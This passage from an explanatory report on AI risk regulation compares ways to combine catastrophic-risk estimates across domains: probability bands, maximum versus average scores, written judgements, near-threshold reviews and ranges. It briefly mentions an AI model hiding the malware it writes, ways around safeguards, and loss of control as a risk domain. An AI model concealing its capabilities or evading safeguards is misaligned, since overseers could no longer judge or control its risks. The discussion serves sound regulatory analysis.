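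Jackson and colleagues also note that most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Checking each pair of inputs for a link is a lot of work, because ten inputs make 45 pairs. Adding detail with little data to support it can make matters worse, since the result looks more accurate than it is.

The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but these catastrophes haven't happened. The workshop's participants suggested partial checks, such as predicting the results of an uplift trial before adding them to the model. They also favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. That would help a developer decide what to do first,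 but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether the developer is within 0.04%.

### Bands, maximums and averages

One way to avoid false precision is to use broad bands instead of exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and three co-authors, borrows the method nuclear engineers use to trace the paths to an accident and estimate their risk. Assessors describe a scenario, then place it in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands run from about even odds down to less than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate, which counters the temptation to report a low one.

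Wisakanto and co-authors warn that reducing risks to one number hides how they differ and interact. Their report card therefore shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, along with the highest level overall, which isn't a total. Suppose ten unrelated scenarios each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing the same harm. The chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200, but the highest level reflects only 1 in 2,000. An assessor could also make a model look safer by splitting one 1-in-200 scenario into ten narrower ones.

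A regulator could avoid this by using another of the method's outputs, a grid that counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood. If ten scenarios fall in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one happens is at most 1%. The bands would give an upper bound on the listed risks without anyone estimating exact probabilities. The tool was still in early user testing when the paper appeared, so there is little evidence yet on whether different teams would choose the same bands.

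Other assessment schemes combine risks in simpler ways. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) compares twelve schemes from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes. Most concern qualities such as fairness, reliability and privacy, not catastrophes. Half assign numbers to some risks, but only a few have a numerical rule for combining them. Those rules take the highest score, average the scores, or add some and subtract others.

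The rule for combining domain scores can change which model ranks as riskier. Suppose one model scores 4, 1, 1 and 1 in four domains, and another scores 3 in all of them. The first is riskier if models are ranked by their highest score, but the second is riskier if they are ranked by their average (3 against 1.75). If each extra point means ten times as much risk, the highest score gives the right ranking, because the first model's risks add up to 10,030 units and the second's to 4,000, counting a score of 1 as 10 units. The average is right if each point adds the same amount of risk. Schemes that use numbers mostly attach them to verbal descriptions such as "moderate", which don't specify how much risk a point adds.

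Averaging can also lower a model's score when more dangers are counted. If a regulator added a fifth domain in which the second model scored 1, the model's average would fall from 3 to 2.6, even though its total risk would rise.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that experts agree on how to weight risks for particular fields or uses, because the same risk can matter much more in one than in another. This approach would suit a medical tool better than a frontier model, which has no single use.

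### Lighter ways to consider the whole

A regulator could instead require a written judgement on the overall residual risk, as the European Code does. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and ways around the safeguards. Company frameworks often leave out this margin.

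A written judgement makes someone responsible for the total and for scenarios that cross domains. In clear cases it can also correct the ranking, because the developer or regulator can reject a model that passes every trigger but is fairly dangerous in every domain. But without a figure, the total has no fixed limit, and two developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. A company also has a strong reason to approve a model it has already spent a fortune on. Regulators could reduce this problem by making developers state, before training begins, which results would lead them to hold the model back.

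A rule could also require an automatic review when a model comes close to several triggers at once, for example when it reaches 80% of the threshold score in at least three of four domains. One reason to do this is that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each domain that testers missed enough for the model to be over the line. If the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that the model is over at least one of the four lines. If weak testing caused the same error in every domain, that chance would be only 10%, but a model over one line would be over all four.

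Such a review would mainly improve the ranking, because a model just under every threshold would no longer be treated the same as a harmless one. It would use existing test scores, so developers couldn't avoid it by lowering a risk estimate. However, it wouldn't limit the total or ensure that the thresholds in different domains permit similar risks. The 80% cutoff would also be arbitrary, and it wouldn't correspond to 80% of the risk. In the earlier example, a score of 48 is 80% of the threshold of 60, but the estimated risk at 48 is only 44% of the risk at 60. An arbitrary cutoff matters less here than in a ban because crossing it only triggers a closer look.

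Regulators could also ask for ranges instead of single estimates. Suppose the regulator's limit on the listed dangers is 1% a year, and assessors give these ranges for one model.

| Domain | Lowest reasonable estimate | Highest reasonable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Cyberattack | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Automated AI research | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Loss of control | 0.001% | 2% |

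The chance of at least one catastrophe is then between 0.1% (the largest of the low estimates) and 2.7% (the sum of the high ones), so the regulator can't tell whether the model is within the limit. The model would pass if better evidence reduced the high estimate for loss of control to 0.3%, because the high estimates for the other three domains add up to 0.7%. More research on cyberattacks alone couldn't settle the question.

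Ranges reduce false precision and help a regulator treat equal risks equally, because they show when two domains have similar estimates but very different evidence. They don't remove the incentive to report low figures, since a developer can lower the top of a range. The regulator also still has to set a limit and decide what to do when a range includes it. Lohn uses two measures, Belief for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and Plausibility for what the evidence can't rule out. If Belief is below the limit and Plausibility is above it, the regulator still has to decide whether the developer must prove that the model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.
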